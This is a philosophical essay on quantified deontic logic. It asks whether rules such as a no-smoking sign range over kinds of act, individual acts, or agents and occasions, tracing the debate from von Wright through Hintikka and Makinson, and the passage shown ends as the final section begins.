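# Do permissions and prohibitions range over individual acts, or over agents and occasions?

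## What do "permitted" and "forbidden" apply to?

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition. It starts from ordinary rules, such as that tenants must pay the rent, visitors may park behind the building, and nobody may smoke in the waiting room. Nearly all such rules are general. A hospital that hangs a "No smoking" sign in its waiting room isn't referring to any particular act of smoking.

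A no-smoking sign states a general rule, but the rule can be read in three ways. It may apply to smoking as a single general thing. It may instead apply to the particular acts done in the room, such as each puff. Or it may apply to people, forbidding each of them to smoke at every moment they spend there. A visitor can ignore the difference, but a logician who wants to formalize the rule has to choose a reading, because what the letters in a formula stand for determines which statements the notation can express and which inferences are valid.

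### Theft, and this theft

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright opened *Deontic Logic* (1951), the paper that launched the modern subject, with the preliminary question of what "things" people pronounce obligatory, permitted or forbidden. He answered "acts", but the ordinary word has two meanings. It can mean what he called an act-qualifying property, such as theft. It can also mean what he called an act-individual, a single case that falls under the property, such as the taking of a certain bicycle from a certain rack last Tuesday.

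Von Wright admitted that the word "act" perhaps suits the individual cases better, but he reserved it for the properties for verbal convenience. He then declared that deontic words apply to the properties and never to the act-individuals. The choice of word is harmless, but the claim about deontic words is a thesis about what rules concern, and the paper contains no argument for it.

Von Wright's labels changed over the years, and by *Act and Ability*, the third chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), he was calling theft and murder "generic acts" or "act-categories". We will use the plainer terms "kind of act", for example murder, and "individual act", for example Brutus's killing of Caesar. The same chapter defines an individual act as the doing of a generic act by a specified agent on a specified occasion. The agent and the occasion aren't enough to identify an individual act, because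 a person can open a window and close a door at the same time. Von Wright made this point in an essay for Hilpinen's collection *New Studies in Deontic Logic* (1981), and concluded that the name of an individual act must also mention what kind of thing the agent did.

The thesis that deontic words apply to kinds of act is an old one. Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in their historical survey *Deontic Logic*, report that writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, including Leibniz, usually applied deontic concepts to actions, by which they meant kinds of action. The wording of public notices also suggests this view. "Smoking permitted" and "Trespassing prohibited" attach the deontic word to a noun for a kind of act, without mentioning a person or a time.

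### The three operators

A deontic operator is a symbol that turns the name of a kind of act (or, in later systems, a sentence) into a statement about what is permitted, forbidden or obligatory. Von Wright took permission as his starting point and left it undefined. If A names a kind of act, PA is the statement that A is permitted. In a smoking compartment of a train, smoking is permitted. The other two operators follow by adding "not" in the right places:

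- FA, "A is forbidden", means not-PA. Theft is not permitted, so it is forbidden.
- OA, "A is obligatory", means not-P-not-A. Disobeying the law is forbidden, so obeying it is obligatory.

In the smoking compartment, a passenger may smoke or refrain from smoking, so both the act and its negation are permitted there. Von Wright called such acts indifferent. In the non-smoking compartment, refraining is permitted and smoking is forbidden, which makes refraining obligatory.

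One could start from O instead of P. Most systems do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains, and they define the other operators from it in the same way. Von Wright came to doubt that permission is merely the absence of a prohibition. Someone with express permission to smoke seems to have something that a person lacks where smoking is unregulated. This doubt is about what permission is, so one can set it aside while asking what permission applies to.

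In not-A, "not" stands in front of the name of a kind of act, so it can't mean "it is false that". Von Wright defined not-A as the act that an agent performs if and only if he does not perform A. For example, not repaying a loan is the negation of repaying it. The definition mentions an agent but no time, and the formula PA has no letter for the agent. If a man smokes at nine and sits quietly at ten, we would want to say that he performed smoking at nine and not-smoking at ten, but the notation of 1951 cannot express this.

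"And" and "or" also join names of acts into names of more complex acts. Von Wright wrote that speaking loudly or smoking is permitted in the reading room if and only if speaking loudly is permitted or smoking is permitted. The corresponding law for "and" fails, because a person may be free to promise a gift and free to keep it for himself, but still be forbidden to do both.

Because von Wright starts from kinds of act, A is a name and not a sentence, so it cannot stand by itself as a statement of fact. Hilpinen and McNamara point out that "if A, then PA" and "it is obligatory that A be permitted" are therefore ill-formed in the 1951 system. Von Wright could express that one act commits a person to another by making the compound act "A only if B" obligatory, but he could not write a conditional rule that imposes a duty because something has happened.

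Later logicians removed the restriction by letting the operators apply to whole sentences, as in "it is forbidden that someone smokes" instead of "smoking is forbidden". Goranko (2020), in *How deontic logic ought to be*, describes this as a move from a logic of what one ought to do to a logic of what ought to be, and traces it partly to the growth of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, in the 1960s. The change made the logic much more expressive. But a sentence about smoking has to be about somebody's smoking, or about some act that is a case of smoking, so the question of what a rule generalises over arose again, more sharply.

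### "Every" and "some"

Logicians write "every x" as ∀x and "some x" as ∃x, and call the two symbols quantifiers. Their meaning depends on the universe of discourse, which is the collection of things x may stand for. A formula that is true in one universe can be false in another. When the treasurer of a chess club announces that everyone has paid, she means every member, so a non-member who has paid nothing does not make her wrong.

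With a deontic operator in the sentence, the position of the quantifier matters as well. Three friends, Ann, Ben and Carla, have finished dinner and the bill is on the table. It must be that someone pays:

O∃x(x pays)

It does not follow that there is someone in particular who must pay:

∃x O(x pays)

The two formulas differ in scope. In the first, the quantifier is inside the operator, and the duty is that someone pay. In the second, the quantifier is outside the operator but binds an x inside it, which logicians call quantifying in. Hilpinen and McNamara give the example of an overloaded lifeboat in which someone has to go overboard or no one will be saved. No particular passenger has a duty to jump, since if one did, there would be no need to draw straws.

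Permission behaves in a similar way. The same survey gives the example of Casa Paco, a public restaurant where everyone is permitted to have dinner. For every person x, it is permitted that x dines there, but it is not permitted that everyone dines there together, because the legal seating capacity is 40. Von Wright noted the same contrast in Hilpinen's volume, when looking back on his early system. "Everyone is permitted to smoke" gives a permission to each person, whereas "it is permitted that everyone smokes" seems to allow a state of affairs, perhaps one in which they all smoke at once. He doubted that the second was a fair rendering of "it is permitted to smoke", and so doubted that a logic of sentences could fully replace a logic of acts.

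F∀x(x smokes) is clearly the wrong formula for the sign in the waiting room, as it forbids only that everybody smoke, and one person not smoking would be enough to comply. The remaining candidates are F∃x(x smokes), "it is forbidden that anyone smokes", and ∀x F(x smokes), "for everyone, it is forbidden that he or she smokes". These seem to express the same rule, but checking whether they do requires an account of when such formulas are true.

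### Acceptable alternatives

The usual account, which became standard after Jaakko Hintikka, Stig Kanger and others developed it from 1957 on, works with alternative situations: complete ways things might go, whether or not they do go that way. For any given situation, some of the alternatives are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in the given situation holds in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the truth conditions this way:

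- Op is true if p holds in every acceptable alternative.
- Pp is true if p holds in at least one of them.
- Fp is true if p holds in none.

The actual situation need not be among its own acceptable alternatives. People smoke under no-smoking signs, and we can't infer whether something happens from the fact that it is obligatory.

The earlier definitions follow from familiar facts about "every" and "some". Saying that p is false in no acceptable alternative is the same as saying that p is true in all of them, so O is equivalent to not-P-not. The reading-room law for "or" holds because "in some alternative, p or q" means the same as "in some alternative p, or in some alternative q". We must also stipulate that there is always at least one acceptable alternative, because if there were none, everything would be both obligatory and forbidden. Von Wright ruled this out in 1951 with his Principle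 of Permission, by which at least one of an act and its negation is permitted. He reasoned that if both were forbidden, a person would be forbidden to act in any way.

In the example of the three friends, suppose there are three acceptable alternatives, one in which only Ann pays, one in which only Ben does and one in which only Carla does. O∃x(x pays) is true because someone pays in each alternative, but ∃x O(x pays) is false because no single person pays in all three. Similarly, each townsman dines at Casa Paco in at least one acceptable alternative, but no acceptable alternative has more than 40 of them dining there.

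For the sign, F∃x(x smokes) is true if no acceptable alternative contains a smoker in the waiting room, and ∀x F(x smokes) is true if each person in the universe of discourse refrains in every acceptable alternative. The two can differ in truth value only when an alternative contains somebody whom the actual situation does not. Hilpinen and McNamara discuss the general form of this difference and note that it disappears if every situation contains the same individuals. So a hospital that wants its rule to cover whoever might walk in should let x range over all possible visitors, not just those now in the waiting room. The two formulas then agree, and the order of the quantifier and the operator, which is important for the bill and the restaurant, makes no difference to the ban.

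The example with people hides a difficulty with quantifying in. To check ∀x F(x smokes), we take each individual in the universe of discourse and look for that same individual in the alternatives. This is easy with Ann, who is in the waiting room reading a magazine, because everyone understands what it would be for her to be smoking there. If x stood for her reading of the magazine, we would have to look for that same act in the alternatives, and it is much less obvious what would count as the same act.

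### The dispute

Von Wright's paper ends with a short section on ways to extend the system, one of which is to add variables for persons. He suggested considering "x is permitted to do A" or "x permits y to do A" instead of "A is permitted". With quantifiers, these become "somebody is permitted to do A" and "somebody permits everybody to do A". He warned that the resulting systems are considerably more complex, and that many interesting cases, but not all, have a method for deciding which formulas are logically true. In all of these formulas, A still names a kind of act.

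The formalism does not determine what the variables should stand for. Hilpinen and McNamara's account of quantified deontic logic allows both individual actions and agents. The disagreement is over which choice accurately represents what rules mean. Hintikka took a rule about a kind of act to be a statement about every individual act, with x ranging over those acts. David Makinson, in a short paper in Hilpinen's volume, called it "a serious mistake" to use the class of all actual acts as the universe of discourse, and proposed using people together with places, times or circumstances. Von Wright, writing in the same book thirty years after his first paper, reported that opinions still differed on whether deontic words apply primarily to kinds of act or to individual acts. By then he allowed that an individual act can be forbidden because it falls under a forbidden kind.

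## How did Hintikka turn rules into statements about individual acts?

Jaakko Hintikka, a former student of von Wright's, brought individual acts into the formulas of deontic logic in *Quantifiers in Deontic Logic* (1957) and developed the idea in a later paper. He also kept kinds of act. In *Some Main Problems of Deontic Logic*, Hintikka (1970) used capital letters for properties and relations of human acts, and noted that these letters "do not represent individual acts". He added a variable, x, whose values are individual acts. A(x) then means that x is an act of kind A, for example that what Ann did at nine o'clock was an act of smoking.

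### The blank in the name of an act

Hilpinen and McNamara derive this change from von Wright's own position. His "names" of acts are general terms, each of which can be true of many individual acts, unlike the name "Helsinki", which stands for one thing. A general term has a blank in it. For example, "... was a theft" is true or false only when something fills the blank, such as last Tuesday's taking of the bicycle. The blank is easy to miss in the noun "theft" because people can use the word without having a particular theft in mind.

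Their example comes from P. G. Wodehouse. Stiffy Byng orders Bertie Wooster to pinch a cow-creamer, a silver cream jug in the shape of a cow, and so Bertie ought to pinch it:

Ought(Bertie to pinch the cow-creamer)

The words in brackets fit any act of pinching the cow-creamer by Bertie, whether he does it at midnight through a window or at breakfast with a napkin. Let B(x) mean that x is a pinching of the cow-creamer by Bertie. B(x) is neither true nor false while x has no value. The same goes for OB(x), which amounts to "it ought to be a pinching" without indicating what "it" is. But the sentence about Bertie is complete, and anyone who accepts Stiffy's authority will call it true, so something in it must bind the x.

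The deontic operator could do this itself, in the way that ∀x does, and one would then write (Ox)B(x). Hilpinen and McNamara treat that as shorthand and leave the binding to an ordinary quantifier:

O∃xB(x)

In "Bertie ought to perform an act of pinching the cow-creamer", the word "an" corresponds to ∃. As with the friends and the bill, no particular act is required. A theft at midnight fulfils the duty in one acceptable alternative, and a theft at breakfast fulfils it in another. Bertie can have the duty before he has done anything about it, so there need not be any act that makes ∃xOB(x) true.

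Other logicians had come close to this. Sandu (2018), in *La contribution de Jaakko Hintikka à la logique modale*, compares Hintikka's notation with that of Arthur Prior, who used a and b for properties of acts and read Pa as "an act of kind a is permitted". Prior's formula has no symbol for the "an" in that reading. Where he wrote "a or b", Hintikka wrote ∃xA(x) ∨ ∃xB(x), with an explicit quantifier.

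Quantifying over individual acts solves a problem with "not" in von Wright's 1951 system, which could not describe a man who smokes at nine and sits quietly at ten. Von Wright's "not-smoking" did not distinguish doing something other than smoking from not smoking at all. If x ranges over the man's acts and S(x) means that x is a case of smoking, then ∃xS(x) and ∃x¬S(x) are both true of him. But ¬∃xS(x), "nothing he does is a case of smoking", is false of him, and it must be true of a visitor who obeys a no-smoking sign.

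Hintikka's language can also express conditional rules, because its operators now apply to sentences. *Obowiązek i wielość światów* ("Obligation and the plurality of worlds"), a Polish review of the collection that contains the 1970 paper, gives the example ∀x(A(x) → OB(x)), which means that for every act, if it is of kind A, it ought to be of kind B.

### Duty, prohibition and permission

Hilpinen and McNamara use the same pattern for the three basic kinds of rule:

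- A duty to do A is O∃xA(x). It is obligatory that some act be an A.
- A prohibition of A is O∀x¬A(x). It is obligatory that every act be something other than an A.
- A permission to do A is P∃xA(x). It is permitted that some act be an A.

To forbid A is to forbid that there be an act of that kind, which gives F∃xA(x). Since "forbidden" means "obligatory that not", this is equivalent to O¬∃xA(x), and so to O∀x¬A(x), "it is obligatory that every act be a non-A". It can also be written as ¬P∃xA(x), "it is not permitted to perform any act of kind A". The word "any" can misleadingly suggest "every" here, but ¬P∀xA(x) would be too weak, because it forbids only that every act be an A.

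The American philosopher Donald Davidson later made the analysis of action sentences behind these schemes familiar. On his analysis, a sentence that reports an action is a claim that there was an event of a certain kind. "Bertie pinched the jug at midnight" becomes "there was an act that was a pinching of the jug by Bertie and that took place at midnight". If this sentence is true, it stays true when the last clause is dropped, which explains why anyone who accepts that he pinched it at midnight must accept that he pinched it. The same reasoning applies to rules. If the hospital forbids that there be any act of smoking in the waiting room, it also forbids that there be an act of smoking there with a pipe, or at nine o'clock, without having to list the ways of smoking.

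Davidson's argument was about ordinary descriptions of what people do and did not rely on deontic logic. It therefore gives good independent support to O∃xA(x) and F∃xA(x), where the quantifier is part of the description of what ought or ought not to happen. It gives no such support to formulas that first pick out an act and then specify what that act is obliged or forbidden to be.

Much earlier support comes from the English legal philosopher John Austin. Hilpinen and McNamara credit him with arguing, early in the nineteenth century, that legal rules quantify over individual actions and not merely over agents. Austin contrasted a parliamentary ban on exporting corn with an order, issued in a time of scarcity, that stopped only the corn then loaded and in port. He would not call the order a law, though it might bind everybody, because it concerned specific acts and not a class of acts. So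 a rule must be general in a second way, besides applying to people generally. But Austin's example does not show that the second quantifier must range over acts, because the permanent ban differs from the emergency order just as clearly if we read it as covering every exporter on every occasion.

The duty scheme doesn't fit every sentence with "must". Makinson, in Hilpinen's volume, accepted O∃xA(x) for "You must pay your membership fee", since a single payment satisfies the rule. But "You must drive on the right" needs a universal quantifier and a condition, because it requires that whenever a motorist drives, he drives on the right. He breaks the rule if he drives on the right once and on the left afterwards, but the rule doesn't require all his acts to be acts of driving. Makinson concluded that grammar alone rarely settles which quantifier a rule needs. His point applies whatever the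 variables range over, so it is an objection to a fixed scheme for duties more than to the use of individual acts.

### Promises

In the rule that one must keep one's promises, two acts are involved, the making of the promise and the keeping of it. Let C(x) mean that x is the making of a promise, and S(y,x) that the act y fulfils the promise x. Hilpinen and McNamara give two versions of the rule:

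∀x(C(x) → O∃yS(y,x))

O∀x(C(x) → ∃yS(y,x))

Suppose that on Monday Ann promises Ben that she will drive him to the airport on Friday, and call her act of promising a. The formula that begins with ∀x applies directly to a. Since a is a promise, it is obligatory that some act fulfil it, so Ann has a duty to drive Ben. Hilpinen and McNamara call such an obligation "detachable" because one can state it on its own, without the "if".

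The formula that begins with O does not imply this duty. It is true as long as no acceptable alternative contains an unkept promise, and an alternative in which Ann never made the promise meets that condition as well as one in which she drives Ben to the airport. Deriving the duty would require the further premise that it was obligatory for her to make the promise. The formula does imply that if a man has promised to help with a burglary, and it is obligatory that no act fulfil that promise, then it is obligatory that he not have made it.

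Hintikka suggested that the version beginning with O can represent a prima facie commitment, a term from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross for a duty that holds unless a weightier one overrides it. The distinction bears on John Searle's *How to Derive Ought from Is* (1964), which Hintikka criticised. Searle argued from the fact that a man had uttered the words of a promise to the conclusion that he ought to pay the money he had promised. This argument needs the detachable version of the rule. According to Hintikka's notes, Searle replied that one can always write "other things being equal" into the conclusion.

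The two versions give different results for Ann only because some acceptable alternatives lack her promise. If all of them had to share her past, every alternative from Monday evening onwards would contain the promise, and the duty to drive would follow from either formula. Hintikka's way of marking the difference therefore works only if alternatives can differ about past acts.

The detachable version also involves quantifying in. Hilpinen and McNamara accept it here, although they reject the corresponding formula for simple duties like Bertie's. It is easier to make sense of with a promise, because Ann's act of promising already exists and the question is whether some other act fulfils it. There is no need to ask whether the promise itself might have been an act of a different kind.

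### Inside or outside the operator?

Hilpinen and McNamara credit Hintikka with this treatment of action sentences, but other readers attribute different formulas to him. Makinson, discussing the 1970 paper, reports that Hintikka placed the quantifier outside the operator in prohibitions. The chess rule against castling out of check then means that for every act x, it is forbidden that x be a case of castling when the king is in check, or ∀xF(Cx), where C now stands for castling out of check. Makinson also reports that Hintikka favoured a universal quantifier for permission. Sandu, who works from the 1957 paper, gives ∀xO¬A(x) "or perhaps" O∀x¬A(x) for prohibition and ∀xPA(x) for permission. The Polish review counts both F∃xA(x) and ∀xFA(x) as well-formed, so the language allows the quantifier inside or outside the operator.

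The reports all give duty as O∃xA(x). For prohibition, Makinson is probably right about the 1970 paper, and the 1957 paper seems to have been the same, though Sandu's "or perhaps" leaves some doubt. The schemes in Hilpinen and McNamara's survey, P∃xA(x) for permission and F∃xA(x) for prohibition, look like a later regularisation. They have the advantage that "forbidden" still means "not permitted", as it did for von Wright. This fails with ∀xPA(x) and ∀xFA(x), because if some acts were permitted to be of kind A and others were not, the kind would be neither permitted nor forbidden.

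Sandu's explanation of ∀xPA(x) is that a kind of act is permitted if in every particular situation one may perform an act of that kind. This is a natural account of what it is for smoking to be permitted, but it generalises over situations rather than acts. Read literally, the formula means that every act, including Ann's reading of her magazine, is permitted to be a case of smoking.

Hintikka's rules for the operators show that the position of the quantifier matters. In 1957 he stated them using "co-permissible descriptions", which serve as the acceptable alternatives.

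The no-smoking rule with the quantifier inside, O∀x¬S(x), implies the formula with the quantifier outside, ∀xO¬S(x). Suppose the rule holds but some actual act b is permitted to be a case of smoking. Then there is a co-permissible description in which b is a case of smoking. But by the rule, no act is a case of smoking in that description, which is a contradiction.

The converse fails. Suppose Ann only sits down, opens a magazine and coughs in the waiting room. If x ranges over her actual acts, ∀xO¬S(x) is true when none of these three acts is a case of smoking in any acceptable alternative. It would still be true if, in one acceptable alternative, she also performed a fourth act, lighting a cigarette. O∀x¬S(x) excludes that alternative, as the hospital surely intends. One could restore the equivalence by letting x range over all possible acts, just as a rule about people can cover everyone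 who might walk in. But a possible visitor is usually an existing person who is somewhere else, whereas nobody actually performs Ann's fourth act.

Hintikka considered a change to his rules that would have had this effect, by treating an individual that exists in one situation as existing in the others. He could then have inferred ∃xPA(x) from P∃xA(x), and so F∃xA(x) from ∀xFA(x). According to Sandu, he rejected the change because an act of kind A may be permitted even if nobody has ever performed one. This reason needs a further assumption, because ∃xPA(x) requires only that some actual act be permitted to be an A, not that it in fact be one. If Ann's cough could have been a case of smoking, it might make ∃xPS(x) true in a world where nobody has ever smoked. To rule this out, Hintikka would have to hold that the cough could not have been a case of smoking and still have been the same act,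 a point Makinson later pressed against him.

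## Does it make sense to forbid this very act to be smoking?

If Ann's cough could not have been a case of smoking, it is hard to see what a hospital would achieve by forbidding it to be one. Makinson's *Quantificational Reefs in Deontic Waters* (1981) bases its case against Hintikka on this difficulty. Makinson agrees that everyday rules concern kinds of act and contain hidden quantifiers, but denies that these quantifiers range over individual acts. He presents his argument as two visits to hospital waiting rooms, with Hintikka sitting beside him both times.

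### A string of worry beads

The strict hospital has a no-smoking sign, and a visitor there starts to finger a string of worry beads. Makinson calls this particular act a. Hintikka reads the sign as ∀xF(Sx), which forbids each act to be a case of smoking there. Whatever holds of every act holds of a, so he can drop the quantifier and put a in place of x (instantiation), which gives F(Sa). On Hintikka's reading, then, it is forbidden that the visitor's toying with the beads be a case of smoking.

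Makinson found this a most peculiar way of speaking, and he gave the visitor two replies. First, the fingering of the beads could not have been smoking and still have been the same act, so if the visitor had smoked, he would have performed a different act, b. Second, the visitor understands the sign and knows that he would have broken the rule if he had taken out a cigarette instead of the beads. He would have broken it because the rule applies to anyone at any time, and so generalises over people and occasions.

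By the usual truth conditions, F(Sa) is true if a is not a case of smoking in any acceptable alternative. If a could not have been smoking, it isn't smoking in any alternative, so F(Sa) is true. But then F(Sa) is just as true in a tobacconist's shop, because its truth depends on what it is to finger beads and not on the sign. F(Sa) also doesn't imply that the visitor would have been in breach if he had smoked a cigarette, which is what the sign was meant to convey.

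The premise about identity is convincing for beads and cigarettes, but less so for the rule that opens Makinson's paper, the ban on castling when the king is in check. Suppose a player castles on move eight with her king in safety. If her opponent had just given check, she might have moved her king and rook in exactly the same way, and it isn't strange to say that the same act would then have been illegal. Similarly, a librarian who tells two whispering visitors that their conversation must not be a loud one forbids a particular conversation to be of a certain kind, and they know what she means. So a statement of the form F(Aa) makes good sense when A is a manner or a circumstance that the act could have had or lacked. For most acts, smoking is not a manner or circumstance of this kind. Hintikka intended his scheme for prohibitions in general, so it is enough for Makinson that the premise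 holds for smoking.

### Which acts may be smoking?

Makinson allowed that the remark about the beads might be merely odd and not incoherent, and he meant the visit to the easy-going hospital to settle the matter. There the visitor asks a nurse whether smoking is forbidden. She answers that it isn't, although the staff do not encourage it. Hintikka takes her to be denying ∀xF(Sx). If it is not true of every act that it is forbidden to be smoking, there must be an act of which it is not true:

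∃x¬F(Sx)

The visitor knows enough logic to understand this and asks which acts they are. He can see three candidates: his own fingering of the beads, another man's chewing of gum, and somebody's smoking of a cigarette across the room.

Perhaps all three qualify, along with every other act. Makinson says only that the universal statement ∀x¬F(Sx) would then seem to be true, and doesn't explain why that would be bad. Presumably he thought that the nurse had denied only a universal prohibition, and that one should not infer "none" from "not every".

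Perhaps it is forbidden that the fingering or the gum-chewing be smoking, but not that the puffing on the cigarette be smoking, which it already is. Makinson objected that there is no ground for treating the fingering and the chewing differently from the puffing. If the gum-chewing were smoking, it would hardly differ from the smoking that the hospital already tolerates, and nobody would regret losing a session of gum-chewing. He concluded that the distinction lacks "even the vaguest criterion". In his view, "it is forbidden that the act a be of the kind A" is meaningless unless it is a misleading way of forbidding a certain person to do acts of kind A in a certain situation.

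### Only the cigarette

The objection to this answer is weaker than Makinson supposed, because it conflicts with his own premise. In the strict hospital, the visitor insisted that fingering beads could not have been smoking. The same must be true of chewing gum, so there is no point in asking how the chewing would compare with the cigarette if it were smoking. A defender of Hintikka can say that the distinction has a clear ground, since one act is smoking and the other could not have been. The chewing is "forbidden to be smoking" only in the same empty sense as fingering the beads.

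But this defence has a cost that Makinson did not mention, and it seems to me fatal to the formula.

Suppose that nobody ever smokes in the easy-going hospital. The patients read, cough and chew gum. None of these acts could have been smoking, so each is, in the empty sense, forbidden to be smoking. ∀xF(Sx) is then true, which would mean that smoking is forbidden there, although the nurse said it wasn't and the management never made a rule. If a single visitor had smoked with the nurse's permission, the formula would have been false. But a permission can't depend on whether somebody uses it, as Hintikka himself accepted.

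The formula works better for acts of smoking. If b is somebody's act of smoking a cigarette under the sign in the strict hospital, F(Sb) is true because no acceptable alternative contains b. This comes close to "b ought not to have happened", which is a sensible comment on a breach. (Makinson mentions a different analysis, on which b itself is forbidden, but leaves it aside.) The problem arises for acts that are not smoking, which are nearly all acts.

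### All of them

The other answer, that every act qualifies, is not absurd. "Not forbidden" means "permitted", so ∀x¬F(Sx) is the same as ∀xP(Sx), which is Hintikka's formula for "smoking is permitted". The nurse's reply would then imply that smoking is permitted in her waiting room, which is how most visitors would understand it. This answer also removes an earlier difficulty with Hintikka's schemes, under which a kind of act could be neither permitted nor forbidden. If all acts in the room have the same status, either all are permitted to be smoking or all are forbidden to be smoking.

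This requires the fingering of the beads to be a case of smoking in some acceptable alternative. The formal semantics allows this. The models that Hilpinen and McNamara describe assign each predicate a set of individuals in each situation, so the individual *a* may belong to the fingerings of beads in one situation and to the smokings in another. But the models provide no reason to call it the same act in both.

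*Geach's Deontic Quantifier* (Lokhorst 1999) discusses the English philosopher Peter Geach's proposal to treat "ought to pay" as a predicate that attaches to a person. Geach wanted to distinguish "John ought to beat up Tom" from "Tom ought to be beaten up by John", which wrongly puts the duty on Tom. Lokhorst showed that a standard deontic logic with quantifiers can define such predicates if it can also form complex predicates. His definition relies on constants that denote the same individual in every possible world. This is unproblematic for John and Tom, since anyone who knows John can imagine him behaving better. Using such a constant for the fingering of the beads assumes that the same act can be identified across possible worlds, which Makinson disputes.

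One way to make sense of the sameness is to start from the words that Makinson gave to Hintikka. "What you did just now" can be a label for the fingering of the beads, or a description that fits different acts in different alternatives, as "the winner of the race" fits different runners depending on how the race goes. If it is a description, "what you did just now might have been smoking" is an ordinary truth, because the visitor might have been smoking at that moment.

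However, the visitor and the moment then stay the same from one alternative to the next, and it no longer matters which act he actually performed. If Ann coughs over her magazine at nine o'clock, F(Sx) has the same truth value for the cough as for the reading, and would have had it whatever else she had been doing. The variable for acts serves only as a roundabout way of indicating who, where and when. This is very nearly the paraphrase that Makinson offered at the end of his argument. He was right about what such sentences could mean, but the answer "all of them" leads to that paraphrase because it makes the act irrelevant, not because it is incoherent.

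### The quantifier inside the operator

Both hospital scenes depend on ∀x standing outside F, where Makinson reported that Hintikka had put it. Hilpinen and McNamara's scheme for prohibition, O∀x¬S(x), has it inside. To deny this prohibition is to assert

P∃xS(x)

On the inside version, the nurse means that some acceptable alternative contains an act of smoking. The visitor's "which ones?" has no answer, just as "which of us?" has none when three friends learn only that somebody must pay the bill. Nobody need ever have performed the act, so the easy-going hospital poses no problem for this version, even if all its patients are non-smokers. Makinson concluded that it is a mistake to take "the class of all actual acts" as the universe of discourse. The inside version doesn't do that, because its quantifier ranges, in each alternative, over the acts in that alternative.

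Hintikka's remark about the worry beads is harder to avoid. O∀x¬S(x) implies ∀xO¬S(x), so he can still derive F(Sa) and make the remark. But it is now a trivial consequence of the rule, not an explanation of what the rule means. Deontic logicians have tolerated odder consequences. Hilpinen and McNamara discuss one that the Danish philosopher Alf Ross pointed out: in the standard systems, if it is obligatory to mail a letter, it is obligatory to mail it or burn it. Some logicians reject the principle behind this inference. Others, including Héctor-Neri Castañeda, reply that the conclusion is correct and merely odd to utter. That reply is easier to accept for the beads, because F(Sa) doesn't suggest any way of complying, whereas "mail it or burn it" suggests a wrong one.

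Makinson's argument about the universe of discourse seems to have drawn little direct discussion. Even Makinson leaves it out of his annotated list of publications, where he says the paper draws attention to how common hidden quantifiers are in ordinary deontic statements. The nearest thing to a published reply comes from Hilpinen and McNamara, who remark that an agent's duty to do A does not mean that some particular act ought to be an A, but insist that quantifying in over acts is sometimes intelligible. In effect, they accept Makinson's objection to the outside formula but keep individual acts in the universe of discourse. On the difficulties, they twice refer the reader to "McArthur, 1981", which is not in their bibliography. They almost certainly meant Makinson's paper of that year, which is listed there.

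Their example of intelligible quantifying in, the rule about promises, passes the worry-beads test. Applied to the fingering of the beads, the rule implies only that if the fingering was a promise, some act ought to fulfil it. This is harmless, since the fingering wasn't a promise.

In the survey's semantics, a relation can hold in a situation only between things that exist there, so an act can fulfil Ann's promise only in alternatives that contain the promise. "It is obligatory that some act fulfil Ann's promise" is therefore true only if every acceptable alternative contains it. This is reasonable if the alternatives share Ann's past up to the present. If they don't, her duty to drive Ben to the airport would imply that she had been obliged to make the promise. Quantifying in over acts is thus safest with acts that have already taken place, whereas a no-smoking sign is mainly about acts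 that the hospital hopes will never take place.

### Two situations

A small model shows when the position of the quantifier matters. Let u be the actual situation and v its only acceptable alternative. To check ∀xO¬S(x), one lists the acts in u and looks for each of them among the smokings in v. To check O∀x¬S(x), one lists the acts in v and sees whether any of them is smoking there. Four cases are enough:

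| Acts in u | Acts in v | ∀xO¬S(x) | O∀x¬S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a and b, neither of them smoking | true | true |
| a and b | a and b, with b smoking | false | false |
| a | a and c, with c smoking | true | false |
| a and b, with b smoking | a, not smoking | true | true |

When u and v contain the same acts, both checks cover the same ones, so the formulas agree. They differ when v contains an act of smoking, c, that nobody performs in u, as in the easy-going hospital with no smokers.

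The inference that fails here is an instance of the Barcan formula, which logicians named after Ruth Barcan Marcus:

∀xOG(x) → O∀xG(x)

The Barcan formula can fail only if an alternative contains individuals that the actual situation lacks. Hilpinen and McNamara give a counterexample. Suppose that only ten people are left in the world and this is evident to all of them, so each ought to believe that there are just ten. In an alternative with more people, the ten hold this belief, but the additional people need not. Hintikka considered and rejected a change to his rules that would have made the formula valid.

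The converse, O∀xG(x) → ∀xOG(x), needs the opposite guarantee, that the alternatives contain every individual in the actual situation. A ban on smoking doesn't need this guarantee. In the last case in the table, somebody smokes in u, and the act b is missing from v. Since b isn't in v, it isn't smoking there, and both formulas are true, as they should be, because a rule still holds when somebody breaks it. But a rule that every act in a reading room ought to be quiet does need the guarantee. Suppose b is the slamming of a door, and v contains only a, the quiet turning of a page. The inside formula is true because everything in v is quiet. The outside formula is false because it requires the slamming itself to occur in v and be quiet there.

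Stipulating that every situation contains the same people is a harmless simplification. The same stipulation about acts, which might be proposed to avoid these problems, has a drastic result if an act cannot change its kind, as Makinson held of the beads. Suppose somebody smokes, and call the act b. By the stipulation, b occurs in every acceptable alternative, and since it keeps its kind, it is smoking in every one of them. Smoking is then obligatory. The same reasoning applies to theft, or to any other kind of act that anyone ever performs, so no prohibition could ever be broken.

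We can keep the stipulation if we distinguish being in the universe of discourse from being performed. Let x range over all possible acts, whether or not anyone performs them, and let S(x) be true in a situation if somebody performs x there and x is a case of smoking. Then the Barcan formula and its converse both hold, and the two versions of the no-smoking rule agree. This also answers the visitor's question, since the acts that are not forbidden to be smoking are the smokings that somebody performs in an acceptable alternative, including Ann's smoking of a cigarette that she might have lit at nine o'clock and didn't. Makinson's verdict on "all actual acts" doesn't rule out this approach.

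But it is unclear how to tell one unperformed act of smoking from another, or how many such acts Ann did not perform at nine. Von Wright's definition of an individual act suggests identifying them by agent, occasion and kind. A rule about smoking fixes the kind, so only the agent and the occasion vary. The possible acts of smoking then correspond to the pairings of a person with an occasion, and ∀xF(Sx) amounts to "for every person and every occasion, it is forbidden that this person smoke on that occasion", which is how the visitor with the worry beads understood the sign.

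## What changes when a rule ranges over agents and occasions?

To write down the visitor's reading of the sign, one needs a notation for who does what, and when. Von Wright supplied one in his 1981 essay, where [p](a,o) means that agent a on occasion o does p. The letter p stands for something generic, such as smoking, and gives a true or false statement only together with an agent and an occasion. The ban in the waiting room becomes

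∀a∀oF[smoke](a,o)

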